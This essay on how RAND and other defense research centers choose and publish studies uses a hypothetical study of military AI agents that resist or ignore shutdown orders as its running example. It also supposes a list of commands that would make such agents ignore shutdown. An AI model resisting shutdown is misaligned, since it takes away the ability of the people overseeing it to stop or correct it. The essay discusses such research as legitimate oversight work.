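A center can start some of its research without a request. The Department of Defense instruction allows "independent research", in which a center explores a topic of actual or potential interest to the department with its primary sponsor's knowledge but without the sponsor's explicit direction. The possibility of losing control of military AI would easily qualify as such a topic.

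Defense centers have difficulty paying for research on their own ideas. All ten work under contracts that reimburse their allowable costs, so they can't finish a study under budget and spend the savings on that research. Some also receive a fee for ordinary business costs that the contract would not otherwise cover, which may include working capital and facilities.

HigherGov (2026), a database of federal contracts, lists a January 2026 order to RAND for $953,000, titled "Project Air Force (PAF) - Need for Fee 2025". The listing has no breakdown of what the money was for. The order equals about 1.7% of what Project Air Force spent in fiscal 2025. At 2021 prices, it would pay for only about two and a half staff years of independent research, even if RAND spent all of it that way. That is unlikely, because a fee is supposed to cover other costs too.

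A center can spend more than the fee on independent research by using its reserves or other money set aside for that purpose in the contract or sponsoring agreement. Another rough measure is GAO's project count, in which about 7% of projects at the study and analysis centers, or 42 a year, did not begin at the department's request. Some of those may have come from Congress, and GAO did not say how many the centers started themselves.

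These centers choose the topic for perhaps 2% to 7% of their work, which at Project Air Force would be between two and a half and nine staff years. The estimate could easily be wrong, because it depends on one payment whose purpose is unclear and one percentage that is about a decade old. But only a large error would change the conclusion that sponsors control most of the agenda.

Among other kinds of centers, MITRE has an internal research program, and the Energy Department's laboratories have an allowance for discretionary research. Both arrangements are probably better suited to experiments on AI models than to advice about policy.

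RAND could still use a few staff years for a short study of how AI agents behave when someone tries to shut them down, and show the results to the officer's boss. A worrying result might persuade him to pay for the full study he had turned down. RAND also paid for some of its own studies during the Cold War, and it can now use gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy for work outside its federal centers.

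### The case for letting sponsors choose

Sponsors' control over the questions has advantages. An office that asks for a study usually has a decision to make, so someone with authority will read the answer. Researchers who choose their own topics can spend a year on a report that no decision-maker reads. According to the Air Force, a 2010 Project Air Force study of aircraft repair helped it make decisions that saved up to $300 million a year. Defense officials told GAO that a 2013 RAND study of why weapons programs went over budget contributed to changes in policy and training.

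These examples don't show how often sponsors use the research they pay for. In 2019, GAO found that neither the department nor the primary sponsors tracked whether offices followed the centers' recommendations, though Project Air Force had started tracking its own recommendations in 2015. The military also estimated the savings itself. Still, an office will probably pay more attention to a study it requested than to an unsolicited one.

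Access is probably a bigger advantage for research on AI. The work sponsor is supposed to assign knowledgeable staff to the project and help the center get the data it needs. The officer could give RAND records of what her unit's agents had done, including any times they ignored an instruction, and introduce the researchers to the people on duty at the time. Without a sponsor, the researchers might have to rely on public information about quite different systems.

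The case for letting sponsors choose studies is much weaker when no office is responsible for the problem. In 2013, RAND's National Defense Research Institute developed measures for judging a Pentagon program to reduce the threat from infectious diseases and biological weapons, and officials said the department used them. The normal process produced this study of a potentially catastrophic danger without difficulty, but the program already existed and its managers needed to know whether it was working. If no Pentagon office is responsible for preventing a loss of control over AI, no official has the same reason to ask RAND how well the department is doing.

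Sponsors could deal with this by assigning a subject instead of a question. Gallo describes critics of the Energy Department who want the government to set a laboratory's overall direction and let the laboratory decide how to pursue it. The Air Force could similarly give Project Air Force five staff years to find the worst things that could go wrong with its use of AI. The researchers would keep their access and still have an office waiting for their findings, but the office would not have to know in advance which danger to ask about.

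## Who decides whether a study is published

If Project Air Force finished the officer's study and concluded that nobody could reliably shut down her unit's AI agents, the researchers could tell her office immediately, but they would need the government's permission to tell the public. The finding could stay private in at least six ways. Some of them protect real secrets, but in others the finding stays private simply because an official doesn't reply.

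### How a finished study stays private

Classification is the strictest barrier to publication. If the study described how the Air Force defends its networks, an official could classify those passages, and only people with a security clearance and a need for the information could read them. The rest of the report could still be published. Under the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), authors should put classified material in a removable section when they can, so that more people can read the rest.

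Some unclassified material also can't be published. Laws, regulations and government-wide policies require agencies to protect controlled unclassified information, which includes technical information with a military or space application. A detailed description of the software the agents use to block intruders would probably qualify, but the machine learning principles that universities teach would not.

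Technical documents also carry one of the department's six distribution statements, a line on the cover specifying who else may have a copy.

| Distribution statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | Federal executive agencies |
| C | Federal executive agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its contractors |
| E | The Department of Defense only |
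| F | Only those the responsible office approves |

For statements B to E, the responsible office must give a reason, but only as a category such as "vulnerability information" or "test and evaluation", so a reader can't tell which passage caused the problem. If a technical report arrives without a statement at the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's research library, the library automatically treats it as E, which keeps it inside the department.

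An office may not use these markings to keep information from Congress. The markings also do not authorize it to withhold unclassified information about the department's policies and programs, including evaluations of how well its equipment works, unless another rule exempts that information from release.

A contractor may need the Pentagon's permission to publish even a report with nothing sensitive in it. *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard contract clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the federal acquisition regulation (DFARS), bars contractors from releasing any unclassified information about the contract or a related program without the contracting officer's written approval. It exempts information that is already public and certain research projects that involve no protected defense information.

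The research exception mainly helps scientists. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a Pentagon memo that made classification the only proper way to restrict unclassified fundamental research for security reasons. Fundamental research is science and engineering work that researchers would ordinarily publish. A university experiment on why AI agents resist shutdown might qualify. A study of an Air Force unit's agents, based on the unit's own records, probably wouldn't.

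The department also reviews official information on military and national security matters before its release. Under the Department of Defense's *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019), reviewers look for protected information and check compliance with national and department policy. The instruction leaves contractors' own disclosures to separate security rules, but the Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021), a web page updated in 2025, includes defense industry work products in the mandatory reviews.

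The policy check is easier to misuse than the security check. Under the instruction, department personnel who study or teach at a university or military school may publish work that disagrees with official policy if they describe the policy accurately, reveal no protected information and don't jeopardize the department's interests. The instruction has no similar provision for researchers at an FFRDC. An author can appeal a refusal, but the appeal goes to another Pentagon official.

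Finally, a study can go unpublished because nobody asks to release it. The Department of the Army's *AR 5-21 RAND ARROYO CENTER* (2018), the regulation for RAND's Army center, gives a sponsor 30 days to review a report, starting only when the sponsor receives the completed document with a request to publish it. Researchers who have moved on to another project, or who suspect that the sponsor would prefer not to be asked, may never send that request, and the study then stays unpublished without any official having refused it.

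The regulation also has no remedy for a missed deadline, so if an Army sponsor doesn't respond in time, nothing is released to the public. The Pentagon is stricter about deadlines for sharing documents internally. If an office doesn't answer a request for a technical document marked F within 30 days, the document can go to other parts of the department.

Researchers also need clearance to publish work that their center starts itself. The Army regulation allows the Arroyo Center to spend up to 25% of its budget on exploratory and supporting analysis. This limit doesn't show how much the center actually spends, but it suggests that Arroyo may be able to devote a larger share of its budget to work it starts itself than the 2% to 7% estimated earlier for study and analysis centers.

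### Security and embarrassment

The officer's study might include a list of commands that make the agents ignore a shutdown order. Withholding the list would be sensible, because an enemy could use it. The study might also conclude that the Air Force deployed the agents before testing its shutdown procedure. Publishing that conclusion would embarrass the people responsible but wouldn't help an attacker much.

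Many findings would be harder to sort. If the procedure failed in one test out of five, that figure would be the best evidence for the researchers' criticism, but an enemy could also learn from it that the agents were worth attacking. A reviewer might remove it out of concern for security or to protect a general. Outsiders would see a report without the figure, or no report at all, and couldn't judge the decision without reading what the reviewer took out.

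A sponsor's behavior can sometimes indicate whether it is withholding a study for security reasons. An official worried about secrets should be able to point to particular passages and accept a version without them. If the sponsor refuses to release a version that is already unclassified, or gives reasons unrelated to secrecy, security is probably not the main concern.

### The Army and the Iraq planning study

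The Army did both of these things with a RAND study of the Iraq war. Soon after the invasion in March 2003, it asked RAND's Arroyo Center for an authoritative account of the planning, the fighting and the occupation. Two generals sponsored it: James Lovelace, the Army's chief operations officer, and David Melcher, who oversaw the Army's development. RAND had reviewed earlier wars in the same way, and nobody expected a dispute.

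Michael Gordon of the New York Times revealed the dispute on February 11, 2008. History News Network's *Army Buried Study Faulting Iraq Planning* reprints the opening of his article, and The Rag Blog's *George W. Bush* reprints most of it. RAND had given the Army a secret version of the study and an unclassified one, which it hoped the public could read and use to prepare for future conflicts. The Army had published neither. The Times obtained a draft and found criticism of nearly every organization involved in the planning, including the White House, the Defense Department, the State Department and the military command that ran the invasion.

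According to Gordon, RAND submitted the study in the summer of 2005, but RAND later wrote that it had submitted the final draft in October 2004. The Army may have received more than one draft. Either way, the Army had held the study for more than two years when the article appeared.

Timothy Muchmore, a civilian Army official, said that the researchers had taken a broader view than the Army wanted, and that some of their findings were of limited value to it because they were outside its responsibilities. *Faulty Preparations for the Iraq War* (2008) quotes a later part of the article, in which Lovelace complained that the study lacked the perspective the Army needed for future planning. A Pentagon official who knew about the episode said instead that Army leaders feared the report would cause friction with Donald Rumsfeld, a powerful defense secretary, and draw them into the political argument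 over the war.

Muchmore had a point about scope, because a chapter on a quarrel between two cabinet departments was of limited use to the Army, which couldn't make the president settle it. But Congress and the White House could have used the chapter, and the Army could have ignored it without keeping the whole report from them. The official's explanation fits better with the refusal to release an unclassified version, though it rests on one unnamed person's account.

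According to Gordon, the Army's regulations for the center already forbade officials to "censor" analysis or prevent the spread of material critical of the Army, but this didn't get the study published. The rule also may not have covered the main source of pressure, because the sponsors seem to have worried less about criticism of the Army than about how its civilian boss would react to criticism of himself.

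### What RAND eventually published

Later in 2008, RAND published the unclassified study as *After Saddam*, by Nora Bensahel and six colleagues. The table compares the Times's quotations from the draft with the published summary and final chapter.

| Subject of the criticism | Draft | *After Saddam* |
|---|---|---|
| The quarrel between the Defense and State Departments | "never mediated by the president or his staff" | The National Security Council "seems not to have mediated" it |
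| The Defense Department | "lack of capacity for civilian reconstruction planning and execution" | The same words |
| The State Department's study of Iraq's future | Of "uneven quality" and not "an actionable plan" | Perhaps not "a workable plan", but it "raised many of the right questions" |
| Tommy Franks, the general in charge of the invasion | A "fundamental misunderstanding" of how to secure postwar Iraq | He treated the war and its aftermath as separate, which arguably made a stable Iraq harder to achieve |

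Most of the substance survived. The authors still concluded that the United States had "neither the people nor the plans" to handle what followed Saddam Hussein's fall, and that the invasion force had needed more troops. They also kept their criticism of other departments, which Muchmore had considered outside the Army's purview. These parts are gentler about the president and Franks, but the Army may not have been responsible. RAND's reviewers could have asked for the changes, or the authors could have reconsidered a few sentences.

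The delay probably did more damage than the editing. In 2005, the United States was still deciding how to run the occupation, and Rumsfeld still ran the Pentagon. By the time the book came out, he had left, and many former officials and independent analysts had publicly reached similar conclusions.

Other volumes took longer or never appeared. In 2008, RAND listed eight volumes from the project and marked six as unavailable to the general public. One of the six had the same authors as *After Saddam* and nearly the same title, so it was presumably the restricted version. The overview volume, *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (Perry, Darilek and colleagues, 2015), was not marked as restricted but came out about nine years after its final draft of January 2006. The editors had used only unclassified sources. They included sections called "A Plan Without Resources" and "Planting the Seeds of Failure",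 and warned readers that some of their recommendations might already have been carried out. The delay could have had an ordinary cause, since a long book with many authors is easy to put off.

The Army did publish one damaging study in 2008. *On Point II*, a history of almost 700 pages, criticized the plan for the occupation of Iraq, according to Small Wars Journal's *Occupation Plan for Iraq Faulted in Army History* (June 2008). The Army produced this history itself, so the case is weak evidence about how sponsors treat an FFRDC. An organization may find it easier to publish criticism when it controls the wording. But the Army was clearly willing to admit serious mistakes in Iraq, at least once the defense secretary who had overseen the planning had left office.

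### The Army's current rule

In 2012 the Army revised the regulation that governs its research center at RAND, and RAND still described it as in effect in its annual report for 2021. Under the regulation, a sponsor may not block a report because it criticizes the Army or disagrees with the sponsor or Army leaders. The sponsor must approve public release unless the report contains factual errors that RAND has not corrected, or classified, proprietary or sensitive information that isn't authorized for release.

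Under this rule, the Army could not withhold the Iraq study for being too broad or unhelpful. It also could not withhold a study for criticizing the defense secretary, since that is not a permitted reason. To delay a report, a sponsor would have to find an error or claim that something in it was sensitive.

An Army sponsor that wanted to block the release of a RAND study might not find it difficult to give a permitted reason. The Army's regulation doesn't define "sensitive" or give anyone the job of settling disagreements about whether something is an error. Suppose RAND wrote that the Army had no reliable way to shut down its AI agents. The sponsor might call this a factual error because the Army had a written procedure, while the researchers might reply that the procedure didn't work. The regulation ends with a checklist for internal audits, but none of the questions are about whether sponsors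 met the 30-day deadline or had a permitted reason for refusing release.

The rule covers only the Arroyo Center. Publication of the officer's study would depend on the department-wide rules and on whatever the Air Force had agreed with RAND. Studies from the center that MITRE runs for the Defense Department would also depend on the department-wide rules and on that center's own agreement, which would need similar wording to provide the same protection.

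### RAND's policy and donors' terms

RAND puts its monographs through peer review and tells readers that its publications don't necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. Peer review may help researchers defend an unwelcome finding if a sponsor calls it an error, because experts have already checked it, but the reviewers can't give permission to publish.

During the Iraq dispute, RAND's spokesman, Warren Robak, said that RAND tried to publish as much of its research as possible, either in unclassified form or in classified form for people with clearances. A "published" report can therefore be one that only a few hundred officials are allowed to read. Robak also said that RAND had a longstanding practice of not discussing unpublished work. That is understandable, since an agency would be reluctant to open its files to an adviser that complained to reporters, but it means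 that RAND itself probably won't tell the public when a sponsor blocks a study.

A foundation can't classify a report and has no equivalent of the Pentagon's review office, so it can claim a right to approve the text only through an agreement with the recipient. Someone checking a think tank's independence should therefore read its grant agreements to find out whether the donor sees drafts, can demand changes or must give permission to publish, and on what grounds it can stop paying. A right to comment on drafts is fairly harmless if the researchers can ignore the comments, but they may find that harder when the donor is about to decide whether to renew the grant.

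The government can also review a think tank's work because of its staff's past jobs. The Department of Defense requires former employees and contractors to use its prepublication review process to ensure their publications don't compromise national security, as their nondisclosure agreements require. A former Pentagon official at a foundation-funded think tank might have to submit a paper on military AI for review, even if no federal money paid for it.

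Donors have less formal power over publication than military sponsors do, but there may be no written limit on how they use their influence. An Army regulation bars sponsors from blocking a report because it is critical, while a donor who persuades a think tank to drop a report may not be breaking any rule. If the donor does this in conversation, there would be no written record of it.

### What known disputes can show

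The public learned of the Iraq dispute because the Times obtained a draft, but some studies are more likely to leak than others. The Iraq project involved dozens of researchers and many interviews, and reporters were eager for anything about how the war had gone wrong. A three-person study of AI shutdown procedures would have far fewer possible leakers and might interest nobody until there was an accident. Known disputes therefore probably overrepresent large studies of famous controversies. Counting them gives a minimum number of blocked reports, but not the share of reports that are blocked.

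To estimate how often sponsors block reports, an auditor would need to know which projects RAND asked to publish, when the Army replied, and its reason for each refusal. Comparing the number of projects with the number of publications would not give this rate, because some of the Arroyo Center's projects may have been briefings or quick answers that nobody meant to publish. The Army could release totals without revealing anything secret.

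After a memo of August 4, 2026, the Pentagon restricted public access to the online database of the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC). The American Historical Association objected in a letter to the leaders of the armed services committees in Congress. RAND's Arroyo Center sends its cleared final reports to DTIC or to another archive that the sponsor chooses. RAND also puts many reports on its own website, so the restriction probably matters more for work by less prominent contractors.

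The Pentagon also stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports that month, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). It said the cuts to its independent testing office would save money, while critics warned that they could lead to costly mistakes. If an FFRDC now reported that an AI-guided weapon worked well, outsiders would have one fewer public source for checking that claim.

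## What RAND studied on Air Force money

Most of the rules described so far did not exist in RAND's first fifteen years. The Air Force paid for most of RAND's research then, yet RAND still told the Air Force that its bombers were in the wrong places and that an American nuclear weapon might go off without orders. The early Cold War can therefore help show what lets a sponsored research center study a catastrophe honestly and what makes that harder.

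### A broad contract and a loan from Ford

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces during the Second World War, wanted civilian scientists to keep working on air power after the war. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes how Arnold planned Project RAND in October 1945 with a researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several people from Douglas Aircraft. By March 1946 the project was running as a division of Douglas. Its first report, two months later, concluded that existing technology could put a satellite into orbit. According to RAND's anniversary volume *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), General Curtis LeMay asked for the report within three weeks because he knew the Navy had ordered one too. RAND finished two days before the Navy's contractors.

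The Air Force gave RAND a lot of room. The project's statement of work, which LeMay's office wrote in 1946, covered RAND's whole program in one sentence, while sponsors today have to describe each project in detail. A RAND speaker read the statement to an Air Force audience in about 1955. It called for "scientific study and research on the broad subject of air warfare" and asked RAND to recommend "preferred" methods. RAND and the Air Force took "preferred" in the economist's sense of the cheapest way to do a given job or the most capability for a given budget.

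The sentence was broad enough to cover some of the first research on artificial intelligence. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, spent several summers in the 1950s at RAND doing Air Force-sponsored research. He, Allen Newell and the programmer J.C. Shaw wrote one program that, as Simon later admitted, "played poor chess" and another that proved elementary theorems in logic.

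The arrangement with Douglas lasted two years. Douglas's managers worried that housing the Air Force's adviser looked like a conflict of interest and would hurt their chances of selling aircraft to the Air Force. RAND's researchers were uncomfortable in a company that existed to make products. RAND became a nonprofit corporation on May 14, 1948, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, and took over the Air Force contract from Douglas that November.

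The Ford Foundation helped pay for the separation with an interest-free loan and a guarantee for a bank loan. The size of Ford's loan is uncertain. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* lists $1 million as the operating capital from both loans combined, while its *RAND Corporation* lists $1 million as Ford's loan alone. In 1952 Ford expanded the loan so that RAND could diversify its research.

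Philanthropy helped fund RAND from the start. The Ford Foundation's money made RAND independent of an aircraft manufacturer, but the Air Force still supplied most of RAND's income. Because the money was a loan, Ford probably also had less influence than it would have had with an annual grant, since RAND didn't have to reapply every year.

### A study the pilots hated

The Air Force kept its contract with RAND even though most of its officers hated RAND's first big study of strategy. Edwin Paxson, a mathematician, led the analysis of how to bomb the Soviet Union, which his team finished soon after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. They made calculations for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike, and settled on a huge fleet of cheap bombers much like those of the Second World War. Most Air Force officers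 were pilots, and they had hoped RAND would recommend an aircraft that could do far more than existing ones.

They also had better reasons to reject it. The study ignored how little fissile material the United States had, so many of its cheap bombers might have had no atomic bomb to carry. Hounshell, drawing on a 1996 dissertation by the historian David Jardini, calls the study a debacle. RAND's next large study, on air defense, also failed to produce a workable general method. In 1951 RAND gave up on a complete theory of air warfare and turned to narrower problems.

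The Air Force kept paying RAND after a bad study. A study can be unwelcome because it is wrong, and a sponsor that drops an adviser for that reason may just be protecting its money. But if the Air Force had stopped paying, RAND might not have lasted long enough to do the better work that followed.

### Where to put the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help it choose sites for new overseas bases. Its first jet bombers had a short range, so many had to take off from near the Soviet Union. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst who wrote about the episode in RAND's anniversary volume, says the Air Force expected a list of bases and a plan for assigning bombers to them. Air Force planners assumed they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to get their bombers off the ground first.

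*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared ways of basing the bomber force that the Air Force expected to have from 1956 to 1961. The comparison covered each base's distance from the targets, the best places to enter Soviet airspace, its source of supplies, and the points from which the Soviets could attack it. Basing bombers close to the Soviet Union shortens the flight to their targets but also makes their bases easier for Soviet bombers to reach. Bombers based in the United States are safer, but they need tanker aircraft to refuel them on the way to their targets.

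The researchers worked out how the distances together affected the cost of the force, the number of bombers that enemy fighters would shoot down, and the number the Soviets would destroy on the ground. The Air Force had wanted the best bases for striking first, but losses on the ground mattered so much that the RAND team told it to look instead for bases from which enough bombers could survive a Soviet attack and strike back. That meant abandoning or reinforcing many overseas bases and relying more on tankers and long-range bombers.

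The Air Force paid for all of this. The title page of the report by Wohlstetter and colleagues lists the Project RAND contract and the headquarters office that monitored it, with a disclaimer that the conclusions were not official Air Force opinion. According to a later RAND report, the work began in the summer of 1951 and sped up in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff. The first phase ended in 1953 with a summary and a long series of briefings, and the full report came out in April 1954.

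Builder says that many in the Air Force disliked the advice, and that the researchers made themselves unpopular by pressing it so hard. But he credits them with moving American nuclear policy from striking first toward being able to strike second. Time's *Top Hand at Rand*, a profile of RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, put the saving from abandoning vulnerable overseas bases at $1 billion a year. Builder had some reason to tell a flattering story, since he had worked at RAND for 27 years and was writing for a celebration of its work for the Air Force. Hounshell, who had no such reason, also thinks the study probably influenced Air Force policy more than any other RAND systems study before 1962.

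In the basing study, RAND's researchers replaced a narrow question about sites with a more important one about survival, and nobody had to approve a new task order first. The Air Force officer's office, by contrast, might have narrowed her question about AI agents.

The study was still easier for the Air Force to accept than Paxson's had been. It concluded that the bombers were in the wrong places, which the Air Force could fix by spending money on tankers, runways and shelters. A conclusion that the country needed fewer bombers would probably have been much harder to accept.

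### Weapons without locks

Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, studied how an American nuclear weapon might explode by accident, or because someone with access to it set it off without orders, in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958). In a recollection quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, Iklé wrote that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that sometimes a single airman might have had access to a weapon.

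No nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, so researchers couldn't estimate the risk by counting past explosions, just as they can't for AI catastrophes today. But they could still ask who could get to a weapon and what would stop them, and suggest changes that would help whether the risk was large or small.

Iklé suggested putting locks on the weapons themselves, so that a person standing next to one could not set it off alone. He also wanted more weapons to have sensors that would prevent them from firing unless the sensors detected the conditions of authorized use. A bomb's sensor might, for example, block detonation unless the bomb had fallen from a great height, so that a fire on the runway could not set off a nuclear explosion.

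The Air Force probably paid for Iklé's memorandum, RM-2251, a study of how its own people and equipment might cause a catastrophe. RAND put "AEC" at the end of a report's number when the Atomic Energy Commission was the client and "RC" when it used its own funds, and RM-2251 has neither.

The memorandum became a key document in the history of nuclear safety, but other people were discussing the danger at the time, so it is hard to say how much Iklé influenced later safety policy. The public can read only a redacted version, which the Reagan presidential library released decades later. The Air Force was evidently willing to pay for alarming advice, but that does not mean it was willing to alarm the public.

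### Civil defense on RAND's own money

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, wanted to know how many people could survive a nuclear war and what would help them survive. In 1957 he began directing a study of "non-military defense", meaning measures such as fallout shelters. Researchers from several parts of RAND contributed, including one who wrote about Soviet civil defense. Kahn used research on how nuclear explosions affect buildings, the environment and living things to argue that the United States could survive a nuclear war and in some sense win one.

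RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) was more cautious. It concluded that such measures might make a nuclear attack less catastrophic and, if the United States won the war, give it "a reasonable chance" of surviving as a nation. It also concluded that they might give the country more freedom in its foreign policy. That last benefit is debatable, because a government that expects to survive a nuclear war may be more willing to risk starting one. Kahn's companion memorandum, *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958), proposed that the government start with a program costing about $500 million.

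RAND paid for Kahn's study out of its own discretionary funds, so he did not need to find an Air Force office that wanted the answer. Civil defense was not the Air Force's job, and a general might reasonably have preferred to spend $500 million on aircraft. But the speaker in 1955 had explained that RAND paid for its private research largely with earnings from government contracts, so taxpayers probably still supplied much of the money for the study.

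He also urged the government to study how the economy could recover after a nuclear war, how to rebuild the population, and how to limit the genetic damage from radiation. Hounshell says that most people found this work "highly unpalatable". Ordinary sponsors might have too, which is the best argument for letting a research center keep some money that nobody else controls.

### What made unwelcome work possible

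Collbohm, who ran RAND until 1967, cared a great deal about its freedom to choose its own research. Former colleagues describe him in *Early RAND* (Digby, 2001), a collection of their recollections. Edward Barlow, who joined in 1948, recalled that Collbohm did not think the Air Force should tell RAND what to study, when to have a result or what the answer should be. Collbohm gave his own staff similar freedom. When an economist briefed him on a theory of foreign aid, which he disliked, he made it fairly clear that he was unconvinced but let the study go through review. A university press published it in 1960.

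Because the Air Force paid for a continuing program, under a long contract with a broad statement of work, researchers could spend years on a subject and change the question along the way. RAND's leaders could also appeal to the superiors of officers who disliked a study. Frank Stanton, a RAND trustee, recalled in a Columbia University oral history that the board and the Air Force's top leaders sat in on each other's briefings. He thought that without their attention nobody would have acted on RAND's work.

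When RAND was free to choose its own subjects, it seems to have mostly chosen the ones the Air Force would have picked. According to the 1955 talk, the Air Force's headquarters offices listed the long-range problems they thought RAND should study in 1954, and RAND was already working on most of them or had scheduled the work. The speaker presented this as a sign that RAND understood its client. RAND also sometimes gave way when the two disagreed. It did not want to take on logistics, which it knew almost nothing about, and recommended that the Air Force find someone else, but the Air Force talked it into starting a program.

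RAND also had few rivals. Goldstein and Miller complained in *Accidental War* (1962) that the subject had no experts, only people who read newspapers and RAND's reports "with more or less vivid imaginations". They were exaggerating, but an Air Force general who disliked Iklé's conclusions would have had trouble finding someone equally qualified to contradict him. A shortage of rivals protects researchers from their sponsor, but it also means their mistakes may go unnoticed.

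RAND's own money helped pay for work like Kahn's, but it also had other uses. One former employee gratefully remembered that Collbohm used fee income to fly staff first class between California and Washington. Today's centers also have to choose whether to spend their fees on research or on other things.

The Air Force encouraged RAND to publish unclassified work. By about 1955 RAND had produced sixteen books, was issuing about 100 unclassified papers a year, and had placed reports in 40 libraries. Most of the books were about politics, economics, mathematics or the Soviet Union, and few of those would have embarrassed the Air Force. But Barlow remembered an understanding that researchers would not discuss their findings outside Air Force circles.

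Some RAND researchers did disagree with the Air Force, at least about how to run research. Part of the Air Force believed it could specify a new weapon completely enough to order the factory equipment while engineers were still designing the weapon. With Collbohm's encouragement, a group of RAND economists studied past projects and concluded that technical progress was too unpredictable for that. Burton Klein, who led the group, made this argument in *Fortune* in 1958 and complained of "too much direction and control" in military research.

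### The Senate forbids a question

The most direct attack on RAND's choice of subjects came from Congress in 1958, over *Strategic Surrender*, a book published that year by the RAND researcher Paul Kecskemeti. He had worked part-time on this historical study of how nations surrender, starting while Harry Truman was president. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* drew attention to the book that summer. In August, *Time* reported that the Senate had then spent a full day debating what the magazine called "the year's silliest issue": whether the Defense Department was paying people to work out what terms the United States should ask for if Russia conquered it.

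Senator Richard Russell proposed an amendment to stop such studies, and the Senate voted for it. According to American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004), it banned federal spending on any study of surrendering the country to a foreign power, and threatened the salary of any official who allowed one. The article argues that the amendment was unnecessary because Kecskemeti had written a work of history.

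The senators were not entirely mistaken, however. *More About Strategic Surrender*, a November 1958 follow-up in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that people had confused Kecskemeti's book with a separate study of survival and surrender that a Pentagon official had ordered. Defense Department leaders assured senators that the work was only theoretical. The confusion made the book look like a plan for giving up, and its title added to that impression.

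The Air Force does not seem to have objected to *Strategic Surrender*. *Air Force* magazine published a review of the book by Amrine in October 1958, and readers could buy the book for five dollars. The Senate's anger affected future work because the amendment barred studies of surrender regardless of their conclusions. Even a study arguing that the United States should never surrender might have fallen under the ban, since its author would have had to consider the alternative.

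That is a serious restriction on research about nuclear war, because someone has to study how a losing war might end before both countries have used all their weapons. The vote gave officials who worried about their salaries a reason to avoid the subject. It is hard to know how much work the vote discouraged, because officials who decide not to request a study seldom leave a record of it. A long contract and a trusting general could not protect RAND, because Congress controlled the general's budget. A similar vote today against studies of losing control of military AI would bind every federally funded center at once, but a think tank funded by donations could continue the work.

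### Two clients who disagreed

Collbohm believed that RAND should have only one client, the Air Force. Barlow recalled that Collbohm did not want to work for the Army or the Navy, and doubted whether the Department of Defense, with its constantly changing civilian leaders, would last. Collbohm wanted the Air Force to trust that RAND was devoted entirely to the Air Force's mission. When Barlow told him in 1960 that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something else, Collbohm said he could, but there would be no money to pay him.

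By the early 1960s the Air Force had come to depend on RAND. Congress was pressing the services to spend less on consultants, and Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, tried to tighten control over RAND. Collbohm refused to compromise and told him the alternative was to close RAND immediately. Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, met Collbohm in April 1962 to seek a compromise. Golden later reported that he had agreed, "with a gun at our head", to keep the old terms.

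RAND's position was weaker than this victory suggests. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, hired RAND researchers and used RAND's budgeting methods to manage the Pentagon. RAND had developed those methods for the Air Force, which rejected them. The Air Force's own adviser had now helped McNamara decide how the Air Force could spend its money. McNamara's office also began funding more RAND research, and the results often conflicted with what the Air Force wanted.

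Hounshell argues that this work alienated the Air Force. The Air Force started building its own teams of analysts, which made it less dependent on RAND, and in 1966 RAND decided to diversify its research. The Air Force had tolerated RAND's private criticism for years, but it was less tolerant when RAND supplied arguments against it to someone with power over its budget.

This was a reasonable fear for any client to have. An Air Force officer will be less frank with an analyst who may be advising the Secretary of Defense next month. But a second client also made RAND harder to punish, since RAND would still have had some income if the Air Force cut its contract. The Secretary's office might also have been interested in a research question that the Air Force turned down. RAND gained security but lost some of the trust that had made its earlier work possible.

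### Restraint inside RAND

RAND's own managers could also discourage unwelcome work. Kahn's July 1958 paper "Why Shelters?" argued strongly for protecting missiles and bombers against nuclear attack. Its preface implied that Larry Henderson, a senior manager, was unhappy about sending the paper to anyone outside the Air Force. Another colleague, George Clement, thought it was, on the whole, "undesirable". They did not stop Kahn from circulating the paper within RAND.

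Builder thought this kind of resistance was common. Someone with a radical idea first had to face specialists whose knowledge it threatened, then managers who worried about annoying a client, and only then the Air Force. He gave most of the credit for RAND's reputation to researchers stubborn enough to get through all that, and less to the institution. His testimony is useful because it comes from a volume that celebrated the partnership with the Air Force, where he could easily have left it out.

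Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. RAND had issued parts of it earlier, but the book was not an official RAND product. He left RAND in 1961 and helped found the Hudson Institute, another policy research organization. His managers' unease does not prove that they pushed him out, since by then he was famous and could attract his own sponsors. Civil defense had been an awkward subject at RAND, but he continued to work on it with federal money. He co-wrote *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense* (Brown, Gastil and colleagues, 1965) under a contract with the Army's Office of Civil Defense, which reviewed the report and approved it for publication.

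### How free was RAND?

People who worked at RAND tend to remember having a lot of freedom there. Digby credits the Air Force with allowing projects that "served the national interest, not just its provincial interests". The anniversary volume calls the relationship a "partnership of trust" that disputes strained but never broke. Former employees may remember their best years too fondly, but Golden, who was on the other side of the 1962 negotiation, gives an account of it that supports theirs.

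Hounshell accepts that RAND was fiercely independent, but he argues that historians have generalized too much about it from the basing study. He includes Smith (1966), whose *The RAND Corporation* was an early book-length history. The basing study is an unusually favorable example, because the researchers challenged the Air Force and it eventually changed its policy. Someone who knew only that story would probably overestimate how much criticism a sponsor will tolerate.

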